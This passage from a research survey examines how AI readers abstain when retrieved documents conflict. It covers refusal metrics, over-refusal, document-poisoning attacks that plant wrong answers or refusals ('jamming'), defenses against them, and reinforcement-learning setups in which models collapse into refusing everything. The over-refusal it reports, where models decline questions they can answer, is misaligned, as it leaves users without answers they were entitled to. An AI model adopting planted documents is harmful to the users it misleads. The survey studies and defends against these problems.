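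The answer rate is therefore a fair measure of how vulnerable a system is to a false document. It is a poor measure of how well the reader recognizes insufficient evidence, and it doesn't measure how the reader responds to contradictions. Adding the original passage next to the altered one would create a contradiction in the documents that the reader could detect and use as a reason to abstain.

### Contradictions that take several steps to find

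Replacing a name or date usually produces a contradiction that a reader can find by comparing two sentences. Lee, Lee and Kim (2025), in *MAGIC*, criticize earlier benchmarks for relying on such substitutions. They generated conflicts from a knowledge graph, a database of facts that link people, places and things. This let them create contradictions that appear only when the reader combines several facts.

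Suppose one text says a singer was born in Lyon. Another says she was born in the same town as her brother, and that he was born in Marseille. No single sentence in the second text contradicts the first.

The table shows how well five models detected the conflicts between two texts.

| Model | One step, one conflict | Several steps, one conflict | Several steps, four conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
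| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.7% | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4% | 59.5% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.8% | 41.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 70.7% | 94.0% |
| o1 | 87.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% |
| Average | 70.9% | 46.1% | 69.2% |

Four conflicts were easier to detect than one, presumably because the model had more chances to notice something wrong. But noticing that two texts conflict is easier than locating the conflict. Mixtral scored 38.8% at locating a single one-step conflict and 12.6% when the conflict took several steps to find. It located none of the conflicts in texts with four of the harder kind.

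All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones probably score higher. The gap between scores on one-step and several-step conflicts is still a reason to report those scores separately. *MAGIC* measures detection rather than abstention, but a model that doesn't detect a contradiction can't abstain because of it. Detection scores also need an accompanying false-alarm rate, since models can report contradictions that don't exist, as GPT-4 often did in the test by Hou and colleagues.

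### People as the reference for abstention

In the tests above, the designers of the edits decided when a reader should abstain. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, had people decide this for each item. They tested models that take video, sound and text together, starting with all three showing the same thing, such as a dog. They then replaced one, two or all three with material about something else, and repeated the question under all eight combinations of original and replaced material. The 255 questions, each with real and AI-generated media, make 4,080 items.

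The questions are multiple-choice, with an option to abstain. Two annotators identified what each source showed, then looked up the answer it supported. They chose an answer if it had more support than any other and abstained if none did. A third annotator settled disagreements.

| Sources replaced (AI-generated media) | People abstain | Gemini 2.5 abstains | VITA-1.5 abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
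| None | 0% | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| One | 0% | 5.5% | 12.0% |
| Two | 1.2% | 20.0% | 25.9% |
| All three | 97.6% | 59.6% | 44.3% |

The main measure, *abstention calibration error*, is the average gap between the model's abstention rate and the human rate over the four rows. For Gemini 2.5 it is (1.2 + 5.5 + 18.8 + 38.0)/4, or about 16 points. That was the lowest error among the ten models tested, all released in 2025 or earlier.

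This score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that never abstains would score 24.7, and VITA-1.5 scored 23.8. VITA-1.5 abstained on 44% of the items where people almost always did, but lost nearly all the benefit by abstaining too often on other items. The measure also compares only rates, so a model could match the human rate while abstaining on different items than people do. With labels for every item, a tester can calculate false and missed refusal rates instead.

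People almost always choose an answer when two of the three sources (video, sound and text) have been replaced, and almost always abstain when all three have, even though the sources usually show three different things in both cases. The answer options probably explain the difference. If only the untouched source supports one of the listed answers, people can choose that answer by elimination, whereas they abstain if no source supports any of them.

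A further experiment supports this explanation. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options for two versions of Qwen3-Omni, accuracy with two replaced sources fell from about 66% to about 6%. The human rates therefore show when people abstain if they are given these options, and can't serve as a target for open questions about contradictory documents. The method would still transfer well to such questions. Annotators could read a set of retrieved documents, record which answer each one supports, and decide whether the set justifies an answer.

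### Newer models without the option to abstain

*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the December 2025 version of Mistral Large, the newest in any of these paired tests. The models received two kinds of evidence, text passages and facts from a knowledge graph. In the simpler part, with 802 questions, either kind was enough to answer. Each question appeared with sound evidence, then with false graph facts beside true text, and then with false text beside true graph facts.

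The share of questions that GPT-5.1 answered exactly right fell from 87.3% to 32.1% with the false facts and to 51.9% with the false text, even though the prompt had warned that the evidence might conflict. This suggests that newer models are still sensitive to contradictory evidence. It doesn't show whether they would have abstained, because the test had no option to abstain and only the original answer counted as correct.

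Some of the loss also comes from responses that gave both answers. Asked where Richard Nixon died, GPT-4o replied "Los Angeles, New York City". When told to reason step by step, it chose Los Angeles alone, on the grounds that the text was more detailed than the fact from the knowledge graph. Only New York City is right, so both responses score zero on exact match, although the second is worse for a user. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues also report F1, which gives the first response partial credit.

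### Edited and natural contradictions

Editing documents is useful mainly because the tester knows exactly what changed and which answer is true. The main risk is that reader models learn to recognize the edits. For example, the calibrator that Chen and colleagues trained on swapped names and dates missed most contradictions of other kinds. A high score on edited documents is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on real ones.

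Natural contradictions usually have a cause, such as an outdated page or a different definition, and the documents often contain clues to it, as in the *Prison Break* example. Replacing a date at random creates a contradiction without such clues, so abstaining is right more often than it would be with real search results. A reader that does well on edited contradictions may have learned to abstain at the first disagreement instead of looking for its cause.

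Editing also limits which questions a test can include. The GRAB-RAG questions that allowed a clean substitution were easier than the rest. With supportive evidence, exact-match accuracy on them was 22.6 points higher for Natural Questions and 10.7 points higher for HotpotQA. RefusalBench includes only questions that leading models had already answered correctly. This restriction makes a failure easier to attribute to the edit, but it leaves out harder questions, where real sources may disagree more.

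A tester can keep the paired design and still use natural contradictions by starting with documents that contradict each other and removing the contradiction. Hou and colleagues did this by rewriting naturally contradictory passages to agree. With search results, the tester could instead replace the documents on one side with the same number of related ones that give no answer. The contradictory version would then be unedited, and any traces of editing would be in the version that the reader should answer.

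## Scores that reward refusing too often, and documents planted to cause refusals

A reader can do well on some of these measures by refusing often, without weighing the documents. A tester can check for this by comparing the reader's scores with those of a few fixed policies. Readers that refuse too easily are also a security problem, because an attacker can plant documents that make them refuse.

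### Three simple policies

Suppose a test has 100 questions:

- On 50, the documents contradict each other and nothing in them shows which is right, so the reader should abstain.
- On 30, the documents agree.
- On 20, the documents disagree but the evidence settles the question, for example because one page is clearly outdated.

A model that answers everything gets 27 of the 30 right, 13 of the 20, and none of the 50. The table compares a *selective reader* with three policies for using this model. The selective reader refuses 42 of the 50 unsettled questions and 4 of the 20 settled ones, and it would have got all 46 wrong.

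| Measure | Always refuse | Always answer | Refuse if any two documents differ | Selective reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 0 | 40 | 27 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 60 | 3 | 14 |
| False refusal rate | 100% | 0% | 40% | 8% |
| Missed refusal rate | 0% | 100% | 0% | 16% |
| F1 of refusal | 66.7% | 0% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Mean accuracy | 50% | 40% | 77% | 82% |
| Total points, λ = 1 | 0 | −20 | 24 | 26 |
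| Total points, λ = 3 | 0 | −140 | 18 | −2 |

A model that always refuses has a missed refusal rate of 0% and a respectable F1. If s is the share of questions that call for abstention, its F1 is 2s/(1 + s). That is 67% here, where s is 50%, but it would be 89% if s were 80% and 33% if s were 20%.

A reader that always refuses has a mean accuracy of 50%, which is higher than that of a reader that always answers. RefusalBench prevents this by also requiring the right reason for refusing. If six reasons are equally common, a reader that always refuses for the same reason gets credit for a sixth of its justified refusals, and its mean accuracy falls to about 8%.

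Under the penalty rule with λ = 1, always refusing scores 0 and always answering scores −20. This ranking is reasonable, because a reader that is wrong more often than right does more harm than good at that penalty. But always refusing requires no judgment about which questions to answer, so a tester should report how far a reader scores above or below the better of these two policies. The selective reader scores 26 points above that policy at λ = 1 and 2 points below it at λ = 3.

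The false and missed refusal rates together expose policies that always refuse or always answer. They are less effective at exposing a policy that refuses whenever two documents differ, because its false refusal rate of 40% makes it look like a cautious reader. Splitting that rate by question type shows that the policy refuses none of the 30 questions with agreeing documents and all 20 of those where the evidence settles a disagreement. The selective reader refuses 0% of the first group and 20% of the second.

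A policy of refusing whenever documents disagree would make no false or missed refusals on a test where every answerable question came with documents that agree. A test therefore needs answerable questions whose documents disagree in ways the reader can resolve, like the 62 questions with outdated pages in CONFLICTS.

The even split also favors the policy. At λ = 3 it beats the selective reader by 20 points, because each of the selective reader's eight missed refusals loses three points. If only 10 of the 100 questions called for abstention and all the rates stayed the same, the selective reader would score about 35 points and the policy about 32.

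### Over-refusal in real readers

Real readers also refuse questions they could have answered, as GPT-4o did on most of the RefusalBench questions with only a minor flaw. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied refusals caused by irrelevant documents. They first asked models each question 16 times without documents. If a model usually answered correctly, they labeled the question as one the model should answer, and otherwise as one it should refuse.

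With no documents, Qwen2.5 7B never refused a question it could answer. With ten irrelevant documents, it refused 35.5% of these questions. When one of the ten documents contained the answer, the rate returned to zero. In one example, the question is when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended, and the retrieved text is about a bobsled event at the same Games.

These refusals are mistakes only if the model is allowed to answer from memory, rather than required to use only its documents. The study shows that extra text can suppress answers the model knows, but it didn't test contradictory documents, so it doesn't show how many more refusals a contradiction would cause.

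Zhou, Huang and colleagues then had the system refuse whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. Their measure of overall accuracy, which counts both right answers and justified refusals, rose from 29.0% to 43.7%, but the false refusal rate more than doubled, to 77.0%. The published rates imply that about 49% of the questions called for refusal. A system that refused every question would therefore have had an overall accuracy of about 49% and a refusal F1 of about 66%, compared with 43.7% and 57% for the threshold system.

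A two-stage version compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents to judge whether the model knows the answer itself or can get it from them. It considers refusing only if neither seems true. This raised overall accuracy to 52.3% and lowered false refusals to 28.2%. The thresholds came from a search on separate questions, and every document in this test was irrelevant, so the results may be worse with an ordinary mix of relevant and irrelevant documents.

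### How AbstentionBench reports precision

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions. Its main measure is recall of refusal, so a model that always refused would score 100%. The best of the 20 models tested, Qwen2.5 32B, averaged 71%.

The researchers also measured precision and F1, and reported most of those results in an appendix. They chose recall as the main metric because precision was close to 1 on most datasets, meaning that nearly all abstentions were justified. Ranking the models by F1 gave mostly the same order as recall did. Recall probably wasn't rewarding indiscriminate refusal for these models.

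A reader can have high refusal precision and still refuse a large share of the questions it should answer, if most questions call for abstention. Suppose 80 of 100 questions do, and the reader refuses 56 of those and 4 of the other 20. Its precision is 93%, but its false refusal rate, which measures the problem directly, is 20%.

The grading may also raise precision. The language model that decides whether a response is an abstention receives a label indicating whether the question calls for one. It is instructed that the label can be wrong, but it may still be less likely to count a hedge as an abstention when the question is labeled answerable.

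Precision was not high in every case. On questions about recent events, it was lower for the Tülu models, which have had further training, than for their base model. It also fell when the judge read a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, since the reasoning often contains doubts that the answer leaves out. Training models to raise recall may also lower precision, so a benchmark should report false refusals next to recall in its main results.

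### How few documents can silence a reader

If a reader refuses whenever its documents disagree, anyone who can add one document to the collection can block an answer. Suppose the reader receives five documents, and each planted one replaces a true one. The true documents all agree, and the planted ones all support the same wrong answer. The table shows how the reader responds under three rules.

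| Planted documents among the five | Follow the majority | Answer if at least four agree | Refuse if any two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | Right | Right |
| 1 | Right | Right | Refusal |
| 2 | Right | Refusal | Refusal |
| 3 | Wrong | Refusal | Refusal |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Refusal |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

If the reader answers only when at least m of k documents agree, and m is more than half of k, an attacker needs m planted documents to produce the wrong answer and k − m + 1 to block the right one. Raising m by one means the attacker needs one more document to cause a wrong answer but one fewer to cause a refusal. A rule that only counts documents can't avoid this trade-off, so the reader has to use other evidence, such as who published each document and whether the sources are independent.

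*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) studies attacks on AI agents that search the web, and classifies how agents respond to a fake document. An agent can adopt the document's claim, or identify the document as a problem and give the correct answer. It can also refuse to answer because the fake document conflicts with the real ones. The paper calls this "cognitive paralysis" and counts it as a successful denial-of-service attack, meaning one that stops a system from doing its job. A right answer that relies on the fake document also counts as a success for the attacker.

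An abstention benchmark might mark a refusal caused by a planted document as correct. The score should depend on whether the real documents alone would have settled the question. The tester, who planted the document, knows this, but the model has to infer it from the documents.

### Research on planted refusals

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) was the first detailed study of planting documents to cause refusals, which it called *jamming*. The researchers used an automated search to create a separate "blocker" document for each question, without access to the system's inner workings. They tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of two datasets.

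A single blocker document stopped between 28% and 73% of the answers, depending on the model and setup. The retriever returned it more than 97% of the time for its own question and never for any other question. Users would have had little reason to suspect an attack, because refusals are common and, unlike wrong answers, can't be fact-checked.

Blockers made for one model worked poorly on others. They prevented no more than 13% of the answers from eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are now old, so the figures don't describe current systems.

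The study also compared resistance to jamming with published safety rankings. Llama 2 7B, which several rankings placed among the safest models, was the easiest to jam. Safety scores partly reward reluctance to answer, and some blocker documents work by triggering that reluctance. The comparison covers only a few models, but it is a reason to test resistance to jamming separately from safety.

Later attacks were stronger. In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), planted text prevented between 65% and 97% of answers on HotpotQA across eight models. The figure for GPT-4 was 79%.

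Some of these refusals have nothing to do with doubt about the evidence. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) examined systems whose prompt tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it can't answer. After an attack, most of these replies were safety refusals that used the prompt's wording. When the researchers removed only that instruction, the model usually refused explicitly. It also kept refusing when its input included documents with the answer. A tester studying contradictions should run both checks, or safety refusals will look like careful abstention.

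Counting refusals also misses the damage from planted documents that make answers vague instead of blocking them, which Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*. A grader that looks only for phrases such as "I don't know" would count these vague responses as answers. Checking whether the response still contains the correct answer would catch them.

### Defenses

Shafran and colleagues found that their blockers were easy to detect because the text looked unnatural. Retrieving ten documents instead of three lowered the share of blocked answers from 72% to 26% for Vicuna 7B, but only from 60% to 51% for Llama 2 7B. Rewording the user's question before the search cut the share to 16% or less. However, even without an attack, the system did not answer between 5% and 14% of the reworded questions, although it had answered the original wording.

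A collection with more correct documents is also harder to attack. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) expanded standard collections with texts that contain the right answer. On Natural Questions, one type of planted refusal succeeded 85% of the time in the original collection and 3% in a moderately expanded one. For one type of planted wrong answer, the rate fell from 62% to 11%.

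They also tested defenses separately against planted wrong answers and planted refusals, using GPT-4o-mini as the reader. The table shows the percentage of questions with each outcome for one attack of each type.

| Defense | Wrong answer planted: reader adopts it | Wrong answer planted: right answer | Refusal planted: reader refuses | Refusal planted: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 27 | 87 | 13 |
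| InstructRAG | 57 | 39 | 0 | 78 |
| Astute RAG | 58 | 39 | 1 | 73 |
| RobustRAG | 31 | 43 | 11 | 78 |
| TrustRAG | 5 | 68 | 1 | 74 |

Astute RAG and InstructRAG, which has the model reason about which documents to trust, nearly eliminated refusals caused by planted documents but hardly reduced wrong answers caused by such documents. A tester who measured only one of these harms would misjudge both defenses.

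TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious documents and then resolves the remaining conflicts, did well on both. But with a wrong answer planted, 27% of its responses gave neither the right answer nor the attacker's, compared with 11% without a defense. Some of these responses may be refusals and others may be different errors, but the published scores don't distinguish them.

### Why one robustness figure is not enough

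The usual metric is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Many papers report it alongside accuracy but without a separate refusal rate, including *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026). A refusal lowers the attack success rate as much as a correct answer does, so a defense can reach 0% by making the system refuse every question.

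*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis by He (2026), tests a system that answers questions about UK building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. He planted five documents for each of 72 questions, left another 78 questions untouched, and compared several defenses. One admits only text from a list of approved documents. Another checks each sentence of the answer against the evidence it cites, and withholds the answer if it can't confirm the sentence.

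| Defense | Attacker's answer | Other wrong or incomplete answer | Refusal | Right answer | Right answer, untouched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Approved documents only | 2.3% | 12.0% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Evidence check | 4.6% | 18.5% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 3.7% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The combination has the lowest attack success rate, but it gives fewer than half as many right answers to the attacked questions as the undefended system and loses most of its accuracy on the others. With the list of approved documents, the attack success rate is only 2.3 points higher than with the combination, and the system gives more than four times as many right answers.

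The evidence check did not detect that the planted claims were false. In the main experiment it never reported a contradiction, and every refusal came from a sentence it couldn't confirm. The list of approved documents doesn't filter by content either, so it would exclude a genuine new amendment along with a fake one. It also can't protect a system that searches the open web.

The penalty rule accounts for lost answers by giving a refusal one point less than a right answer. At λ = 1, the evidence check lowers the score per attacked question from −0.16 with no defense to −0.19. At λ = 3, the check raises the score from −1.31 to −0.65, but always refusing would score higher than either. The attack success rate doesn't count lost answers, so it can't show that the check's benefit depends on λ.

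### Measuring both harms

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, propose running every question four times: with and without planted documents, and with and without the defense. With that design, a tester can report three figures for each number of planted documents:

- *Wrong answers adopted:* the share of attacked questions on which the reader endorses the planted answer.
- *Refusals caused:* the share of attacked questions that the reader answers correctly without the planted documents and refuses with them.
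- *Accuracy on untouched questions*, with the defense switched on.

The second figure differs from the count in the jamming study, which included any question that the system had answered before, even wrongly. A refusal that replaces a wrong answer usually benefits the user, so it shouldn't count as harm.

The tester also has to report refusals that occur without an attack. *Hoist with His Own Petard* discarded the questions that the system already refused before measuring its attack, and on HotpotQA these were 43% of the total. Discarding them isolates the effect of the planted text but leaves out refusals that users would also see. If a system refuses 43 of 100 questions without an attack, and the attack blocks 79% of the other 57, the system refuses 88 in all.

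Testing with a single planted document can make a defense look much better than it is. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that make the system abstain when the search scores of the retrieved passages look unusual. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, two of them caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer. With five planted passages per question, they caught none of the 96 such responses. The system retrieved only five passages, so the planted ones could crowd out the real ones. Refusing whenever documents disagree has the same weakness, since the disagreement disappears once every retrieved document is planted.

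The number of responses counted as adopting a planted answer depends on how the grader treats responses that mention the answer but reject it. When Dahal and Xiong searched responses for the attacker's answer, they found 60 matches in 100 responses both with and without their version of TrustRAG, so it seemed to have no effect. When a language model judged whether each response endorsed the answer, the count was 35 without TrustRAG and 11 with it. Many of the text matches came from responses that mentioned the planted claim to question it.

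However, fewer adopted answers didn't prove that the system was still useful. For 147 of 200 HotpotQA questions without an attack, the judge couldn't determine whether TrustRAG's response was correct.

Grading can also fail in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. A separate test by He used planted notices of fake amendments to three regulations. All 18 responses repeated the fake amendment as current. Ten were still graded as correct because they mentioned the true value before saying the amendment had changed it, for example from a stair width of 800 mm to 900 mm.

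Presenting the disagreement may reduce both harms, because the user still gets the true answer and can see that another source disputes it. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) tested this in a system where several AI agents debate using a shared memory. Showing the agents conflicting claims, instead of reducing the claims to one, cut successful attacks from 22 to 7 out of 122 and raised answer F1 from 0.116 to 0.456. The experiment changed what the agents saw, so it doesn't show how users would respond to an answer that presents several sides. The fake amendments also show that listing both values is not enough if the response presents the planted one as the current rule.

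## Training on abstention rewards and the collapse into refusing everything

Developers can also use an abstention score to train a reader. The penalty rule, which can make a policy of always refusing look acceptable in a test, can cause a model to adopt that policy during training and get stuck in it.

### A reward with three values

*Reinforcement learning* changes a model so that responses with higher rewards become more likely. A common method for questions with checkable answers is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

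1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question.
2. A program or a second model gives each response a reward.
3. Each response gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

A reward that only distinguishes right answers from everything else favors guessing, as accuracy does, so the model learns to stop abstaining. A three-valued reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the penalty rule with λ = 1.

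If a group of eight responses has two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers, the average reward is −0.25, so the abstentions have a positive advantage and become more likely. With four right answers, two abstentions and two wrong answers, the average is +0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely. Training therefore reinforces abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. In principle, the model should learn to answer when it is right more than half the time, which is Chow's threshold for λ = 1.

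Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, reported large gains from this reward. They trained two models on CRAG questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, on reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
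| Reinforcement learning, three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones rose from 5.3 to 37.2 points. On hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with three reward values abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with two was wrong nearly every time.

Wei and colleagues also tried an abstention reward of −0.5, which gave 57.7% right and 26.9% wrong answers, and one of +0.5, which gave 50.5% and 15.8%. They recommend 0 because it gave the largest difference between the percentages of right and wrong answers, but that score gives abstentions 0 points. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, at 51.6 to 49.2.

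### When a fixed reward silences the model

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward to train Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions without documents. Accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes tested. At the smallest, 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response in a group then earned a reward of 0, so every advantage was 0 and learning stopped.

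They traced this "abstention trap" to the makeup of the groups. Early in training, most of the groups that provided a training signal about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever it earns a higher reward than a wrong answer. Groups containing both an abstention and a right answer were too rare to balance this.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that the size of the abstention reward also matters on multiple-choice medical questions. They kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and varied the abstention reward r. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. Before training, Granite 3.3 2B was right on 46.8% of the questions when it had to answer, and Qwen3 4B on 67.5%.

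| Abstention reward | Break-even chance of being right | Granite abstains | Qwen3 abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumped once the break-even point passed its overall accuracy. Qwen3, whose accuracy stayed above the break-even point in every row, kept answering most questions. The test had only about 100 questions, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

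Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) saw a collapse with a much smaller incentive in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B as a search agent, a model that runs its own searches before it answers. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal, so refusing had the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right was below 5%. The model learned to refuse 99.9% of the questions. When trained with no reward for refusing, it answered 49.3% correctly.

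After initial training on 5,000 examples of successful searching, the model refused only 23.9% of the time, even with a refusal reward of 0.2. An agent that hasn't yet learned to search probably fails so often that refusing earns more reward, and once it refuses everything, it never learns to search.

### Why the original model doesn't pull it back

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, known as a *KL anchor*. If the original model answers nearly everything, the anchor should stop it from becoming silent. In August 2026, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that it can fail to do so. The argument has four steps:

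1. Refusing is a separate action. The model first decides whether to answer, and answers with probability a. This probability depends on an internal score v, which training moves up or down: a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).
2. The reward pushes v by a(1 − a) × m. Here m is the expected score from answering, p − λ(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right.
3. The anchor pulls v back toward its original value v₀ by a(1 − a) × β × (v₀ − v), where β is the anchor's strength.
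4. Both forces contain the factor a(1 − a), which shrinks toward 0 as the model stops answering. The distance v₀ − v keeps growing, but too slowly to make up for it.

The table shows this for an original model that answers 90% of the time. The rewards are for λ = 4.5 and a training set in which the model is right 25% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 95% of the time on the rest. For simplicity, the model is equally likely to answer each question.

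| Probability of answering | Factor a(1 − a) | Anchor's pull, relative to its pull at 50% | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0% | −2.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% | −1.18 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 72% | −0.24 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 12% | −0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 2% | −0.002 |

A developer could miss the problem because the average reward (last column) rises toward 0 while coverage disappears. The best possible average score is 0.145, which the model would earn by answering only the questions it knows. Going from answering everything (−2.36) to refusing everything (0) covers 94% of the distance to that score. Che and colleagues show that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so the reward curve looks like ordinary learning that is leveling off.

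The collapse needs three conditions:

- *Answering everything loses points on average.* The model's accuracy over the training questions is below Chow's threshold.
- *Questions share the same limited signal for deciding whether to answer.* A push toward refusing hard questions then also lowers the probability of answering easy ones. If every question had its own score v, the easy ones would be unaffected.
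- *Abstention is an action that the model takes during training.*

In the class of models they analyzed, removing any one of these prevents the collapse.

GRPO also distorts the penalty for wrong answers when a model rarely answers. A group then typically contains at most one answer and otherwise only abstentions, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. In a group of 16, a single right answer has an advantage of +3.9 and a single wrong answer has −3.9, whether λ is 1 or 9. The effective penalty becomes 1, so the break-even accuracy falls to 50%. With λ = 4.5, the model would learn to answer questions it gets right 50–82% of the time, although answering them loses points on average. Discarding groups whose rewards are all equal, a common remedy for stalled training, doesn't prevent the collapse into refusing everything.

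### The collapse in a live model

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 1.5B with short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, without documents. They restricted the first word of each response to one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so they could directly read the probability of answering. Four-fifths of the training questions were ones the model usually got wrong, and the rest were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The penalty was λ = 4.5.

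On 500 other questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. The model still knew the answers. When forced to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time throughout training.

Three control runs used the same questions and anchor but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 in all three, so the signal from the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. In the collapsed runs, the reward's push was 0 at the end of training and the anchor's pull was almost 0, as the theory predicts.

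A larger model, Qwen2.5 7B, collapsed just as fast but later partly recovered. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The average was still only 0.65, so the model continued to refuse many questions it knew the answers to. The theory allows for recovery because questions worth answering still push the score up slightly, but this can take extremely long. The 1.5B runs did not recover within 8,000 steps. The 7B result comes from a single run, so it gives little idea of how often or when larger models recover.

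The experiment is strong evidence for the mechanism but not for how often it occurs in practice. Che and colleagues chose the training mix so that answering everything would lose points, and both models they tested come from one family. They did not test refusals that the model words freely, where there is no fixed point at which it must choose between answering and refusing. Their proofs don't fully cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same parameters both to decide whether to answer and to write the answer.

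They suggest that TruthRL avoided the collapse partly because its training data, which included retrieved documents, may not have met the first condition. Llama's results with documents fit this explanation, since it had more right answers than wrong ones from the start. But without documents, Qwen2.5 7B started with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong, and after training it still answered a third of the questions, mostly correctly. Meeting the first condition therefore makes a collapse possible but not certain. A penalty of 1 doesn't rule out a collapse, because the model in the KARL experiment collapsed at that value.

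### Training confidence instead of refusal

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove refusal from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the system abstains only in use, when the reported confidence is below a threshold. Training rewards both the answer and the report:

- Reward = α × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (outcome − confidence)²

The last term is the Brier score, which is lowest on average when confidence equals the true chance of being right. The weight α is needed because the Brier score alone can reward deliberate errors. The table gives the expected reward for a model that reports its confidence accurately.

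| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score alone (α = 0) | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With the Brier score alone, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. If a reward for correctness is added with weight α = 1, an answer more likely to be right always earns more, but the gain is tiny when the chance of being right is near zero, so Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1.

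Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already used this reward with α = 1 in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They proved that the best policy under it is to give the most likely answer with accurate confidence. They also showed that a logarithmic score can't replace the Brier score, because its penalties have no limit. With it, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns less on average (−0.23) than an answer that is certain to be wrong and is reported with 0% confidence (0).

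Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each, from which they had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Their reward gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a reward for correctness alone, and accuracy was about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other question sets, ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46, which is much better but still too high for a fixed threshold to be reliable. They also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question, which is a serious weakness if documents contradict each other.

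Che and colleagues used α = 2 on the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse. For the 1.5B model, coverage at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to 78–81%, and accuracy and the Brier score also improved. The 7B model reached 98% coverage in a single run. A small added component calculated each model's confidence from its internal representation of the question, so the result doesn't show that confidence stated in words would work as well in this setting.

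A model that reports calibrated confidence also lets an operator change the threshold without retraining. The same model can serve one operator with λ = 1 and another with λ = 9, whereas a model trained to refuse at λ = 1 has that level of caution built in.

### Rewards that change during training

KARL keeps abstention as an action but varies its reward by question. If at least one response in the group is right, the model evidently can answer, so abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining earns +1.

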